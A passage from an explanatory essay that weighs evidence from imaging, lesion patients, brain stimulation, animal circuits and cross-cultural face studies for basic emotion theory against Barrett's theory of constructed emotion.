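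The fifth result modestly supports basic emotion theory, because patterns for the same emotion were on the whole more alike across people than patterns for different emotions. But one person's patterns for anger and sadness resembled each other more than two people's patterns for anger did. The team attributes this to differences in how individuals construct emotion. A more mundane explanation is that brains differ in shape and blood supply, which would make one person's scans resemble each other whatever that person was doing. *Neural Representations of Emotions in Visual, Auditory, and Modality‐Independent Regions* supports the constructionist explanation more directly, because it links brain responses to emotional faces and voices with each person's own concepts of emotion.

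### A map of pleasant and unpleasant

Ma and Kragel used imaging to study what people know about emotions. In November 2026, they reported in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* that the brain may represent valence and arousal much as it represents a place.

They were looking for something like the activity of grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of where it is. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a lattice of triangles. The lattice looks the same when rotated by 60 degrees, so walking in two directions 60 degrees apart should produce more similar activity than walking in two directions 30 degrees apart. fMRI can't detect single cells, but it can detect this 60-degree pattern in larger groups of them.

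In this experiment, eighteen participants saw one facial expression turn into another, or read two phrases in succession. Each change in emotion counted as a move on a map whose axes are valence and arousal. A change from fear to happiness, for instance, was a move towards the pleasant end of the valence axis. Participants then judged whether valence or arousal had risen, fallen or stayed the same, without knowing beforehand which they would have to judge.

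In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, activity was more alike when two moves across the map of valence and arousal were a multiple of 60 degrees apart than when they were 30 degrees off such a multiple. The average correlations were 0.080 and 0.073, a small difference but fairly consistent across participants. Ma and Kragel looked for patterns that repeat three, four, five, seven or eight times per full turn and found none. A grid estimated from responses to phrases also fitted responses to faces, and vice versa. When they built the map from ratings of emotion categories instead, the grid carried over only from phrases to faces.

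They found no such rhythm in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best known, but the scanner's signal was weaker there. *Neurons in the human entorhinal cortex map abstract emotion space* reports a grid-like pattern in recordings from individual neurons in neurosurgical patients, so fMRI may have missed it. Emory University (2026) describes an earlier study from Kragel's laboratory, in which the hippocampus represented particular emotion concepts and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how they relate to each other.

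Constructionists have long argued that valence and arousal are part of all emotional experience, and this is a plausible account of how the brain could keep track of them. But the participants were judging faces and phrases and didn't have to feel any emotion themselves. Someone could know that fear is more unpleasant than surprise whether fear is an inherited response or a learned category. Ma and Kragel also think the map reflects regularities that people learn over time rather than construct anew each time. That is compatible with Barrett's theory, but it suggests that people bring a fairly stable framework to each emotional episode.

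### Heart, skin and breath

Ekman reported autonomic patterns for basic emotions, but by the time Vytal and Hamann wrote, several later reviews had concluded that studies of the body had not found consistent and specific patterns.

Sylvia Kreibig reached a more favourable conclusion in 2010, after reviewing experiments that measured responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. She found that emotions differ considerably in their patterns of response, provided that researchers divide each emotion into subtypes. For example, people who cry when they are sad respond differently from people who are sad without crying, and disgust at something dirty has different effects from disgust at a mutilated body.

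The meta-analysis *Emotion fingerprints or emotion populations?* (Siegel et al., 2018, with Barrett as senior author) tested the broad categories. Emotions induced in the laboratory did change the body, but the average changes did not clearly separate one category from another, and results varied a good deal between studies of the same emotion. Siegel and colleagues took this as evidence that an emotion category is a population of varied instances with no bodily fingerprint.

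The reviews are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose crying raises the heart rate by eight beats a minute and quiet sadness lowers it by six. A meta-analysis that combined equal numbers of both would find an average increase of one beat, with a lot of variation between studies. That average would be correct for sadness as a whole and would hide two quite regular responses. But anyone who divides emotions into enough subtypes will eventually find differences by chance, so Kreibig's subtypes need to hold up in new experiments where researchers specify them in advance.

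Even if they do, the subtypes may reflect what people are doing more than which emotion they have. Crying changes breathing, which affects the heart. A woman crying with relief after her son's surgery may therefore have a pulse more like that of a mourner sobbing at a funeral than that of a mourner sitting silently.

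## What brain damage, brain stimulation and animal circuits show

A brain scan can show that the amygdala is active when someone is afraid, but not whether the fear depends on it. The activity may cause the fear, result from it, or accompany something else that frightened people do, such as holding their breath. To tell these apart, researchers need cases in which something has changed the brain itself. If a woman who has lost both amygdalae can still be afraid, fear doesn't require them. Activity in one spot can set off fear if a weak current there makes a calm man afraid, though the current may also have affected other parts of his brain.

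Researchers can't damage people's brains on purpose, so they depend on illness and surgery and often have only one patient to study. One patient is enough to refute a claim about everyone. For example, a patient who feels fear with no working part of her amygdala left would refute the claim that nobody can feel fear without one. A patient who lacks an ability proves less, because she may never have had it, or her illness may have disturbed other parts of her brain. The ability may also be harder than the others in the test. If fearful faces are harder to recognise than happy ones, many kinds of brain damage could impair recognition of fearful faces first.

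### S.M., a woman without amygdalae

The best-known patient is S.M., a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In the early 1990s researchers found that she had great difficulty recognising fear in photographs of faces, although she knew what fear was. Gazzaniga, in *Emotion*, reports that she could describe frightening situations and recognise fear in a voice. When researchers pressed her to draw fear, she drew a crawling baby and couldn't say why.

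About ten years later, Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues (2005), in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, traced the problem to her not looking at people's eyes on her own. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fearful faces normally. Her amygdalae therefore can't have held her only knowledge of what a frightened face looks like. The amygdalae may instead help people recognise fear by directing their attention to the eyes.

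Her own lack of fear is harder to explain by where she looked. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, took her to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but she held one for over three minutes, said "This is so cool!" and asked 15 times to touch a larger, more dangerous one. She never rated her fear there above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark, laughed at the monsters and poked one in the head. She rated her fear at zero throughout, but said she felt as excited as she does on a rollercoaster.

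She also watched ten frightening film clips with little or no fear, though she said most people would find them scary. Other clips made her laugh or cry out in disgust. For three months she rated her feelings several times a day on a handheld device, and she always gave "afraid" and "scared" the lowest possible rating. She remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid, when people held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint.

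Feinstein and colleagues concluded that the amygdala triggers fear of threats in the outside world. They thought S.M.'s brain could still represent a snake and had the deeper circuits that carry out a fear response, but had lost the connection between the two. They also predicted that danger from inside the body could set off fear without the amygdala.

In the next experiment, S.M. and two other women with the same disease took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that all three gasped, tried to tear off their masks and later called the experience panic. Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked. Yet many healthy participants sweated and had racing hearts just before the test, while the three women showed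 no fear until they breathed the gas.

This rules out the claim that all fear needs an amygdala. The Martinos Center's *'It's All in the Eyes'* describes a paper in which Barrett argues that the amygdala's role in fear is more complex than scientists once believed. But a basic emotion theorist can accept this, because Panksepp's FEAR system is a network, and carbon dioxide may have activated the part that survived.

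S.M. is harder for constructionists to explain than the panic suggests. She had the concept of fear, she was strongly aroused in the haunted house, and she knew other people would be frightened. A constructionist can say that her brain predicted fun, as a runner's brain might before a race, but that doesn't explain why it kept predicting fun with snakes, monsters and films while her disgust and anger seemed normal. Lindquist and colleagues' suggestion that the amygdala responds to whatever is new or important doesn't fit well either, because the snakes fascinated her.

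### Identical twins, different abilities

*Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals* tested nine people who, like S.M., had damage to both amygdalae. Some were severely impaired at recognising fear, while others were almost normal. Most also had trouble recognising other unpleasant emotions. According to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, a 2009 review, half of all reported patients with this damage recognise fear normally.

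Such patients differ in their genes, upbringing and exact injuries, any of which could explain the variation. In *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala*, Becker, Mihov and colleagues could rule out most of these explanations by studying identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease, A.M. and B.G. The damage measured 1.12 cubic centimetres in A.M. and 1.15 in B.G. The team showed photographs of faces to the twins and to 15 healthy women. B.G. misjudged 91.7% of the fearful faces, compared with 16.1% for the healthy women. A.M. did about as well as the healthy women.

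A.M. also startled more at a loud noise while looking at an unpleasant picture, as healthy people do, but B.G. didn't. A.M. had 17 people in her social network and B.G. had nine. When A.M. saw fearful faces in a scanner, parts of her premotor and parietal cortex responded more strongly than in healthy women. Becker and colleagues think these areas had taken over some of the amygdala's functions. Barrett agrees that other networks compensate for the damage in A.M., in *Monozygotic twins with amygdala damage (AM and BG)*.

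This fits Barrett's idea of degeneracy, because it shows that a human brain can use another route to fear. But A.M.'s disease progressed slowly, probably from childhood, so her brain had years to reorganise, and the other route may have developed only after the damage began. We therefore can't tell from her case whether healthy brains use several routes to fear. A basic emotion theorist can also say that B.G.'s case shows what happens when the usual route fails and nothing replaces it.

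Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, injected the twin sisters with isoproterenol, a drug that acts much like adrenaline and makes the heart race. Both became anxious, but only B.G. had a panic attack. A.M. said she felt no breathlessness, although every healthy participant did. Since A.M. was the twin who recognised fearful faces, fear can't be a single ability that one sister kept and the other lost.

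Khalsa and colleagues also caution that both women may have some working amygdala tissue left, that nobody knows exactly when their damage began, and that nobody tested them before it did. Doctors have reported only about 300 cases of the disease in a century, so researchers can't easily find another pair.

### Disgust without the insula

In 2000 the psychologist Andrew Calder and his colleagues described a man with damage to the insula and the putamen, a nearby structure deep in the brain. The man had trouble recognising disgust in faces and in sounds such as retching, but recognised other emotions. He also said disgusting situations bothered him less than they bothered other people.

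The cases of S.M. and Calder's patient are more convincing together than either is alone. If she failed with fearful faces only because they are difficult, he should have failed with them too. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it suggests that recognising fear and recognising disgust depend on partly different brain systems. It doesn't show that either system does only one job, and because Calder's patient had damage in two places, we can't tell from his case which of them mattered.

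Another patient makes it difficult to treat the insula as the source of feelings. In 2013 Antonio Damasio and two colleagues reported on a man who had lost the insula on both sides to a viral brain infection. They found his feelings intact, and argued that feelings begin in the brainstem and are then represented again in the cortex. A person could lose disgust but keep feelings in general, so this doesn't directly contradict Calder. The case is also awkward for constructionists, because the insula is one of the main cortical areas for interoception, which Barrett's theory makes part of every emotion. They would have to say that other areas can support interoception when the insula is gone.

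### What happens when people lose emotion concepts

If people need concepts to recognise anger, those who lose their concepts should lose the ability as well. Semantic dementia allows researchers to test this because it gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words and things mean. In 2014 Lindquist, Barrett and two colleagues gave three patients with this disease photographs of people posing different emotions and asked them to sort the faces into piles, which didn't require them to use emotion words. Healthy people tend to make separate piles for anger, fear, disgust and sadness. The patients mostly separated pleasant faces from unpleasant ones and put different unpleasant emotions together.

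This is some of the best evidence for the constructionist account of how people perceive emotion. The patients could still see that a face was unpleasant, so they hadn't entirely stopped understanding faces. But semantic dementia damages the front of the temporal lobes and often the amygdala as well, so the loss of concepts may not be the only cause. The experiment also tested only how patients perceived other people's emotions, not what they felt themselves. A basic emotion theorist can accept that sorting scowls from grimaces takes knowledge, and still expect a patient to get angry when someone takes her dinner away. To answer that objection, researchers would have to show that the patients' own anger, fear and disgust had also become harder to tell apart.

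### Electrodes in the human brain

Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes place fine electrodes deep in the brain to find where seizures start. They can also pass a small current through each electrode contact and ask the patient what happens. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of 500 such patients, with roughly 10,000 contacts in total.

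Stimulating about 2% of the contacts produced an emotion. The team excluded emotions that may have come from the patients' epilepsy, such as those that matched the feeling a patient had before a seizure. That left 85 contacts in 29 patients. Stimulation produced happiness at 37 of them, fear at 35, depression at seven and anxiety at six.

The emotions didn't correspond neatly to regions. Stimulating the left insula made one patient afraid, another anxious, a third happy and a fourth depressed. Stimulating the left hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, produced fear in some patients, happiness in another and depression in another. One patient felt happy when current was applied to one part of the right superior frontal gyrus and afraid when a stronger current was applied to that gyrus. Stimulating the amygdala produced fear in one patient and anxiety in another.

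These results are evidence against a simple map with one region for each emotion. They are weaker evidence against small, specialised circuits, because the insula is several centimetres long and two electrodes in it may reach different cells. We also can't compare regions by how often stimulating them produced fear, because surgeons had placed the electrodes where they suspected epilepsy. The current also affects more than the cells next to it. When Liu and colleagues examined three contacts in two patients, they found that connections between nearby areas had changed after stimulation. They suggest that the emotions may come from local networks. That would not fit either a one-region theory or Barrett's account especially well.

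The patients may have constructed the emotions they reported. Someone whose heart suddenly pounds during brain surgery tests has good reason to call the feeling fear. Researchers would learn more if they also recorded what each patient was thinking and expecting when the current came on.

### Attack, defence and play

Researchers can target neurons much more precisely in animals than in people. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked other males, females and even an inflated glove. When the researchers silenced neurons in the same area, the mice fought less.

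Another part of the hypothalamus controls defence. When Prabhat Kunwar, Anderson and colleagues activated neurons there in 2015, mice froze or tried to escape. In 2023 a group led by Michael Brecht found neurons in the midbrain that respond when rats play or are tickled, and the rats played less when the group blocked that area.

These experiments support an important part of basic emotion theory. Mammals have circuits beneath the cortex that organise whole patterns of useful behaviour, and activating a circuit can be enough to start the behaviour. Constructionists can accept all of this, but they deny that the attack circuit is an anger circuit.

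### Is the attack circuit anger?

We can't infer anger from attack alone. An animal can attack without being angry, as Panksepp's stalking cat does, and an angry person often doesn't attack at all. One of the experts who replied to The Transmitter calls equating emotional behaviour with emotional states a persistent error. Another points out that electrically stimulating a brainstem can produce the outward signs of anger even after surgery has cut it off from the rest of the brain. We can't be sure that such a brainstem feels anything.

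The best reply is to define an emotion by what it does. Another expert proposes treating fear as a functional state, separate from both feeling afraid and having the concept of fear. A circuit might then count as an emotion circuit if it changed what an animal sought, avoided and learned, but would not if it only moved the animal's jaws.

Kunwar and colleagues tested their defence circuit in this way. Stronger stimulation produced stronger reactions, and the effects outlasted the light. The mice behaved as though the state was unpleasant, showed it in several kinds of behaviour and learned from it. This looks much more like fear than a reflex does. The evidence for the attack circuit is similar. In 2016 Annegret Falkner, Lin and colleagues taught male mice to poke their noses into a port to get access to a weaker male they could attack. The mice sought these fights less when the researchers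 silenced the attack neurons, so the neurons do more than control biting.

This reply answers the objection that animal researchers study only movements well. It also lets them investigate emotion in mice without first settling whether mice are conscious, though LeDoux would say this leaves out the feeling. But it doesn't show that the state is anger. A mouse that works for the chance to attack a weaker rival seems to want the fight, whereas the woman whose opening paragraph the assistant rewrote was angry because someone had interfered with what she wanted, and she would much rather have had nothing to be angry about. To test whether the circuit is involved in anger like hers, researchers could take away a reward that a mouse expects and see whether the same neurons become active, and whether silencing them changes more than the mouse's tendency to bite.

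### A puff of air to the eye

In 2025 Kauvar and colleagues tried to study the same emotional state in humans and mice. They blew puffs of air at the eyes of mice and of patients with electrodes in their brains. In both species, The Transmitter reports, a signal spread across the brain within about 200 milliseconds. A slower, widely distributed pattern followed about 700 milliseconds later, and in the patients its duration tracked the discomfort they reported. Ketamine, an anaesthetic, blocked the slower pattern but not the fast signal, and it also reduced the emotional response. The drug result goes beyond correlation because it suggests that the emotional response depends on the slower pattern.

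The dispute is about whether that response is an emotion. It meets criteria much like those for the defence circuit, since it is unpleasant and arousing, lasts longer than the puff and affects several behaviours. Critics prefer to call it an affective state and reserve "emotion" for cases where someone interprets what is happening. On their view, interpretation explains why a tiger frightens people in the forest but usually not behind glass at the zoo. Supporters can reply that we don't require perception to depend on context in this way. A bright flash looks the same in almost any setting, and we still say that people see it.

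Both descriptions fit the recordings, so part of this dispute is about the word "emotion". The study does little to test basic emotion theory or the theory of constructed emotion, because a lasting unpleasant state could be core affect, and the study didn't compare fear with anger or disgust. One of the experts says he would rarely call his response to such a puff an emotion, unless he became angry at the person who delivered it. Researchers could test whether this makes a difference by giving people the same puff and telling half of them that the experimenter did it out of spite.

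## Are facial expressions of emotion the same across cultures?

In everyday life, people have to guess what others feel from their faces and voices, because they can't observe brain activity. If evolution tied the scowl to anger, an observer can make the same guess in Lagos as in Lima. But her guesses may be less accurate in other cultures if people learn facial expressions from those around them.

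### Making faces, reading them and sorting them

People who call facial expressions universal may mean any of three things. The first is that people everywhere make the same face when they feel the same emotion. The second is that they see the same emotion when they look at the same face. The third is that they sort faces into the same groups, such as scowls and pouts, without being told what the groups are.

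Agreement about what emotion a face expresses is not evidence that people make that face when they feel the emotion. Most theatregoers can name the emotion on a tragic mask, but hardly anyone's mouth turns down like that at a funeral. Russell (2015), in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, points out that we hear melancholy in the baying of wolves and joy in birdsong. Those impressions tell us little about how the animals feel.

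Most of the famous evidence is about how people read faces. Researchers can bring photographs to a remote village fairly easily, but it is much harder to be there with a camera when someone gets angry.

### The Fore and the wild pig

By the late 1960s Ekman had found that students in several countries mostly agreed about which emotion a posed face showed. But they might all have learned to read these expressions from the same films, so he and Friesen went to the Fore of Papua New Guinea and looked for people who had seen no films, spoke neither English nor Pidgin, and had never worked for a Westerner.

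In an early version of the study, Fore participants chose a word for each photograph from a list of six emotions. They agreed well about smiles but much less about the other faces. Ekman and Friesen suspected that people who couldn't read found it hard to remember a list of translated words. In the study they published in 1971, they instead told each participant a very short story and asked which photograph matched it. The 189 adults chose from three photographs and the 130 children from two. In the story for sadness, someone's child had died. In the story for anger, a man was angry and about to fight. In the longer story for fear, a man was alone in his house with no knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig was standing in the doorway.

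Ekman and Friesen also filmed nine Fore people showing how their faces would look if they were the person in each story. American students, who had never met any Fore, then tried to name the emotions.

| Emotion | Fore adults who chose the expected photograph (guessing: 33%) | American students who named the emotion a Fore person was posing (guessing: about 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 92% | 73% |
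| Anger | 84% | 51% |
| Disgust | 81% | 46% |
| Fear | 80%, but 43% when one of the other photographs showed surprise | 18% |
| Sadness | 79% | 68% |
| Surprise | 68% | 27% |

The Fore's choices are strong evidence against the view that facial expressions are as arbitrary as words. They did not choose at random, or agree that a scowl belonged with the dead child. Half of the students' guesses about the Fore anger poses were also right, whereas a stranger would have no idea what the Fore word for anger meant. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* notes that researchers have since replicated the matching result over a hundred times.

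However, the American students did no better than chance at identifying fear. All the faces in both halves of the study were also posed. People posing anger show what they think it looks like, or the face they would make to communicate it, and they may make neither face when they are angry.

### What a short list can teach

People can also beat chance without recognizing specific emotions. Suppose a woman can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. Shown one smile and two unpleasant faces, she will always choose correctly for the happy story. For an unpleasant story, she will rule out the smile and be right half the time rather than a third. If she can also tell whether a face looks tense or slack, she will separate most angry faces from most sad ones. The Fore could therefore have scored 92% for happiness just by telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. Russell's view, which he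 calls "minimal universality," is that people everywhere see whether someone feels good or bad and how activated they are, and that the finer categories come from learning.

The score for fear is harder to explain by valence and arousal alone. The Fore chose the fearful face 80% of the time when the alternatives showed anger, disgust or sadness. An angry face can look just as tense and unpleasant as a frightened one, so the Fore seem to have used something else to tell them apart.

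Participants may have got the answer from the story. A participant who hears that a man is angry and about to fight can choose whichever of three people looks most ready for a fight, without recognising anger in anyone's face. Russell says such studies show that people can select the predicted emotion after someone has told them that one of a few emotions is there.

People can even agree on the facial expression of an emotion that doesn't exist. Russell and his colleagues had children and adults match several standard faces with standard labels, then showed them an unfamiliar face and included the non-word "pax" among the choices. Participants agreed that the new face showed pax because they had already used the other labels for other faces. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that humans have a facial expression for pax. Russell thinks elimination may explain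 the high agreement for some emotions, though not for all.

Instead of giving people a list of emotions to choose from, a researcher can let them describe each face in their own words. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* reviews studies that did this in indigenous societies, and reports that participants in different cultures agreed robustly only about valence and arousal, not about which emotion a face showed. This is what minimal universality predicts. But open answers are harder to score. If one person says "angry", another "about to hit someone" and a third "his brother took his pig", a strict scorer will count three answers, though all three people may have seen the same emotion.

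Most experiments also leave out the situation, though people outside the laboratory nearly always know something about it. Russell prints a photograph of the basketball player LeBron James with raised brows and an open mouth, which basic emotion theorists would score as surprise. The full picture shows James looking up at the hoop, which is unlikely to have surprised him. In a 1996 experiment, people who saw a supposed fear face on someone in an infuriating situation said that the person was angry. Russell had expected that the face would at least determine whether people saw the feeling as pleasant or unpleasant. Later studies showed that the situation outweighs the face in that judgment too, and he admits that he was wrong.

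### Himba piles

In 2014 Maria Gendron, Barrett and two colleagues ran a study that did not use stories. They tested Americans and the Himba, a people of north-western Namibia who had little contact with Western culture. Both groups were given 36 photographs of posed faces showing anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or no emotion, and sorted them into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same way.

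The Americans' piles looked much as Ekman would have expected. The Himba put the smiling faces together and the neutral faces together, but mixed many of the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When describing their piles, the Himba were more likely than the Americans to name an action, such as laughing or looking at something. Other participants heard an emotion word for each pile before they started. This brought both groups' piles closer to the expected ones, although the two groups still differed.

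Free sorting refuted the claim that these categories are obvious to everyone who looks at the faces, but it can't show that the Himba are unable to tell an angry face from a sad one. A Himba participant who put two faces in the same pile because both people were staring at something might have picked out the angry one at once if someone had asked her to.

Gendron and her colleagues think the words helped because they supplied concepts that participants used to interpret the faces. A basic emotion theorist can reply that the words only made the task clear. People can sort 36 photographs in many ways, and a list of emotions shows them which way the experimenter wants. Researchers could test this by using words for emotions that the photographs were never meant to show. The pax experiment suggests that those words might produce equally orderly piles, in which case orderly piles would be poor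 evidence that anyone had recognised an evolved signal.

Researchers have had a similar argument about voices, based partly on studies of the Himba. In 2010 Disa Sauter and her colleagues told Himba and British listeners a short story, such as one about a person grieving for a relative, and then played two wordless sounds. Each group matched the other's sounds to anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and amusement more often than chance, but not to several pleasant states, including relief and triumph. Gendron's team then asked Himba listeners to describe such sounds freely, and found agreement about whether a sound was pleasant but little about which emotion it expressed. Sauter and her colleagues replied that their listeners had succeeded even when both sounds in a pair were unpleasant, so valence could not have been enough. That is a good answer to the objection about valence, but it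 doesn't address the stories' possible influence, since the listeners had to explain how the person in each story felt before they heard the sounds.

*Naturalistic multimodal emotion data* also describes later studies by Cowen and others, in which brief vocal sounds conveyed at least 24 kinds of emotion and people in different cultures interpreted them similarly. Laughter is plausibly universal whichever theory of emotion is right, though it doesn't always accompany amusement.

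### A gasp that means threat

Low agreement on a sorting task could mean that people were confused or bored. We learn more when people agree on an answer that contradicts the theory.

In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and his colleagues reported such a case from the Trobriand Islands, off the eastern end of New Guinea. The researchers spoke the local language and had done long fieldwork there. They showed adolescents several faces and asked them to match each to an emotion, a social motive such as wanting to threaten someone, or both. The Trobrianders agreed with one another much less than Western participants usually do, but they consistently matched the gasping face, with its wide eyes and open mouth, to anger and threat. When the researchers asked adolescents in a second study to point to the person who was threatening them, the Trobrianders chose the gasping face, while adolescents in Spain chose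 the scowl.

This result comes close to what Ekman said nobody had found, a face that clearly means one emotion in one society and a different one in another. The participants can't have chosen the gasping face by elimination or by valence alone, because they could also have chosen the scowling face, which is just as unpleasant. A Trobriander might take a frightened traveller's gasping face as a threat.

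The experiment only tested how people read the face, and a frightened Trobriander may still gasp like anyone else. A defender of basic emotions could say that fear causes the gasp everywhere and that Trobrianders also have a learned custom of using the same face to threaten people. Crivelli and his colleagues note that people in other small-scale societies make similar threat displays. But this defence gives up the claim that a face means the same thing to people in every society, which is the part of the theory an observer needs. It also needs evidence that Trobrianders gasp when they are afraid, which a study of photographs can't provide.

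Reading a face correctly also matters only if it changes what the observer does. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* argues that researchers should study how faces affect people's attention and behaviour as well as what people call them. Many studies of angry faces use only those that most people label "angry", so they can't show whether people also back away from faces they would label differently, such as the Trobriand gasp.

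### How often angry people scowl

To study the expressions people make themselves, researchers have to cause an emotion, or wait for one, and record people's faces. In the early 1970s, Friesen and Ekman secretly filmed Japanese and American students watching unpleasant films. When they were alone, the two groups made very similar faces. When a scientist was with them, the Japanese students smiled more and hid their disgust more. Ekman took this as support for display rules, since both groups seemed to react the same way until somebody else was watching. But all the participants were university students in industrial countries, and the similar faces they made need not be specific to one emotion.

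Later studies measured how often the predicted face appears. In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues examined how often each face comes with the emotion (reliability) and how far it is confined to that emotion (specificity). The journal's editors had picked five authors who initially disagreed, which makes their agreement more convincing than usual. They conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but both reliability and specificity are limited.

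In the Western studies behind the figure Barrett now gives for anger, people scowl in 35% of their angry episodes, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a news report on a later review by her and other colleagues. The rest of the time, they do other things, such as keeping quiet or banging a fist on the table. In Northeastern Global News' *‘Emotion detection’ AI is a $20 billion industry*, she said that people make the expected face "about 20 to 30 percent of the time", and the meta-analysis in the actors study gave an average of 22% across emotions. The figures differ partly because some cover only anger. They can also change with how strictly researchers define a match, since a lowered brow is much more common than a lowered brow with raised upper lids and tightened lips.

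By the 2019 review's standard, reliability of 70% or more would strongly support the common belief about a facial expression, while 20% to 39% would support it weakly. Young children also fell short of 70% in a study Russell describes, which recorded three-year-olds during emotional episodes. Their faces moved a great deal, but matched the full predicted expression in 27% of cases for joy, 11% for fear, 5% for surprise and none for anger. Three-year-olds have presumably had little time to learn display rules that might lead them to hide anger.

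How much an observer can infer from a facial expression also depends on how often people make it without feeling the emotion. Erika Rosenberg and Ekman measured how often people watching a disgusting film made an expression with and without the matching emotion. At moments when people later said they had felt a particular emotion, the probability that they had made the matching expression was 0.50. At other moments it was 0.30. The expressions were informative, but an observer who relied on them would have made many mistakes. Russell adds that a second film did not give the same result.

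A basic emotion theorist can object that laboratory films cause only mild emotions, which Ekman thought may not reach the face at all. But people often fail to smile when they are really happy too. In a 1979 study, bowlers seldom smiled after a good score unless they were facing their friends. The psychologist Alan Fridlund would expect this, because he thinks that faces signal what we intend to do to or with other people. He would also expect some signals to be misleading. An animal that automatically showed its enemies how frightened it was would put itself in danger, so natural selection should have left people with some control over their faces.

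Some of the missing expressions may be there but too faint to see. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* suggests that sensitive cameras may pick up patterns that people miss, and argues that some facial patterns are linked to specific emotions in a way that valence and arousal can't explain. If these patterns were the same in every culture, they would support the claim that emotions cause distinct facial movements. They would give less support to Ekman's claim that the face evolved as a signal, because a movement that people can't see doesn't signal anything to them.

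Much of this evidence comes from Western cities, and a scowling rate of 35% there can't show what angry people do elsewhere. We have posed expressions from remote societies such as the Fore, but we know little about the faces people in these societies make when they are really angry or afraid. The low figures therefore count against a scowl being a dependable sign of anger in everyone, but they don't show whether cultures differ in how often angry people scowl. The link between expression and emotion could be weak but the same everywhere, which is roughly what Keltner and Cowen believe.

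Misreading a person's face can have serious consequences for them, whichever side is right about evolution. Texas sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted eyes showed guilt. According to InternetUA, Barrett and her colleagues' conclusion that nobody can establish guilt or a feeling from a face helped stop her execution in 2022, but an appeals court refused this year to overturn the verdict.

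### What babies see

Infant studies usually show babies the same exaggerated faces used in studies of adults, such as a big toothy smile for happiness or a big scowl for anger. Researchers have tended to assume that babies already know these faces from home.

In November 2026 a team led by Katie Hoemann and Jeffrey Girard looked for the supposedly universal expressions in hour-long monthly recordings that other researchers had made in the homes of infants aged 6 to 17 months. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* reports that the babies seldom saw a full face, and that the full faces they did see rarely matched one of these expressions exactly. The happy face was the most common, appearing 12% of the time that a full face was in view.

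This is a problem for experiments that use such photographs to measure what babies have learned about emotion. A baby may stare at a huge scowl because she has never seen anyone make that face. It also means that infants who come to understand anger probably learn it through voices, words, touch and what happens next, as Hoemann suggests.

The rarity of these faces in the home recordings is weaker evidence against the theory that the expressions evolved. If babies are born ready to recognise a scowl, they don't need to see many. Adults may also have had little reason to be furious or terrified during an hour of filming at home with a baby, and a face that goes with a rare emotion will be rare even if people make it every time they feel that emotion. To measure how reliably the face accompanies the emotion, the team would have needed to know what the adults were feeling. The finding is also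 a problem for the version of constructionism in which children learn what a standard angry face means by seeing it repeatedly. It is less of a problem for Barrett's version, because she thinks that children learn anger from varied examples that share a name.

### Six million videos

In the largest study of expressions across cultures, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and four colleagues used about six million videos from 144 countries to test whether people make similar facial expressions in similar situations. The study involved no photographs, posed expressions or fieldwork in remote villages.

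To classify faces on this scale, the team first had English-speaking raters in India judge what the faces in short clips expressed, then trained a neural network to predict those judgements. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data* reports 186,744 clips. The network learned 16 kinds of expression, including amusement, anger, awe, concentration, pain, sadness and triumph. The 16 did not include fear or disgust, two of the emotions Ekman studied.

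The team labelled the contexts separately. In one experiment, a second network classified each video's topic from its pictures and sound. In the other, a network used text such as the video's title and description. The labels covered thousands of contexts, including weddings, fireworks, protests and sports. Cowen and his colleagues then measured how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 regions of the world. For example, awe was more common than usual in videos of fireworks, and triumph in videos of sport. About 70% of the pattern was the same across the regions.

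The 70% measures how much of the pattern linking faces to contexts is preserved across regions, not how often people made the expected face or how accurately faces revealed emotions. If an awed face appeared in 3% of firework videos and 1% of other videos in every region, the pattern would be perfectly preserved, yet 97% of firework videos would contain no awed face. Cowen's result is therefore compatible with the low reliability that Barrett reports, which concerns how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion.

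Also, nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The study links faces to occasions, and an occasion is only rough evidence of an emotion. Wedding guests, for example, smile for the camera even when they are uncomfortable. People also choose what to film and upload, and the uploaders in these 144 countries have seen many of the same films and many of one another's videos, so the study can't rule out that they learned the shared pattern from one another. Ekman studied the Fore to avoid this problem.

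Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture develops its facial expressions independently. Cultures could have differed in any of the many contexts, but the 12 regions mostly agreed. Constructionists can attribute some of this agreement to shared situations, since people everywhere strain in similar ways when they lift something heavy. But that explanation implies that people's facial expressions are fairly predictable from what they are doing, even if nobody has shown that emotion is the reason.

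### Do the labels build in the answer?

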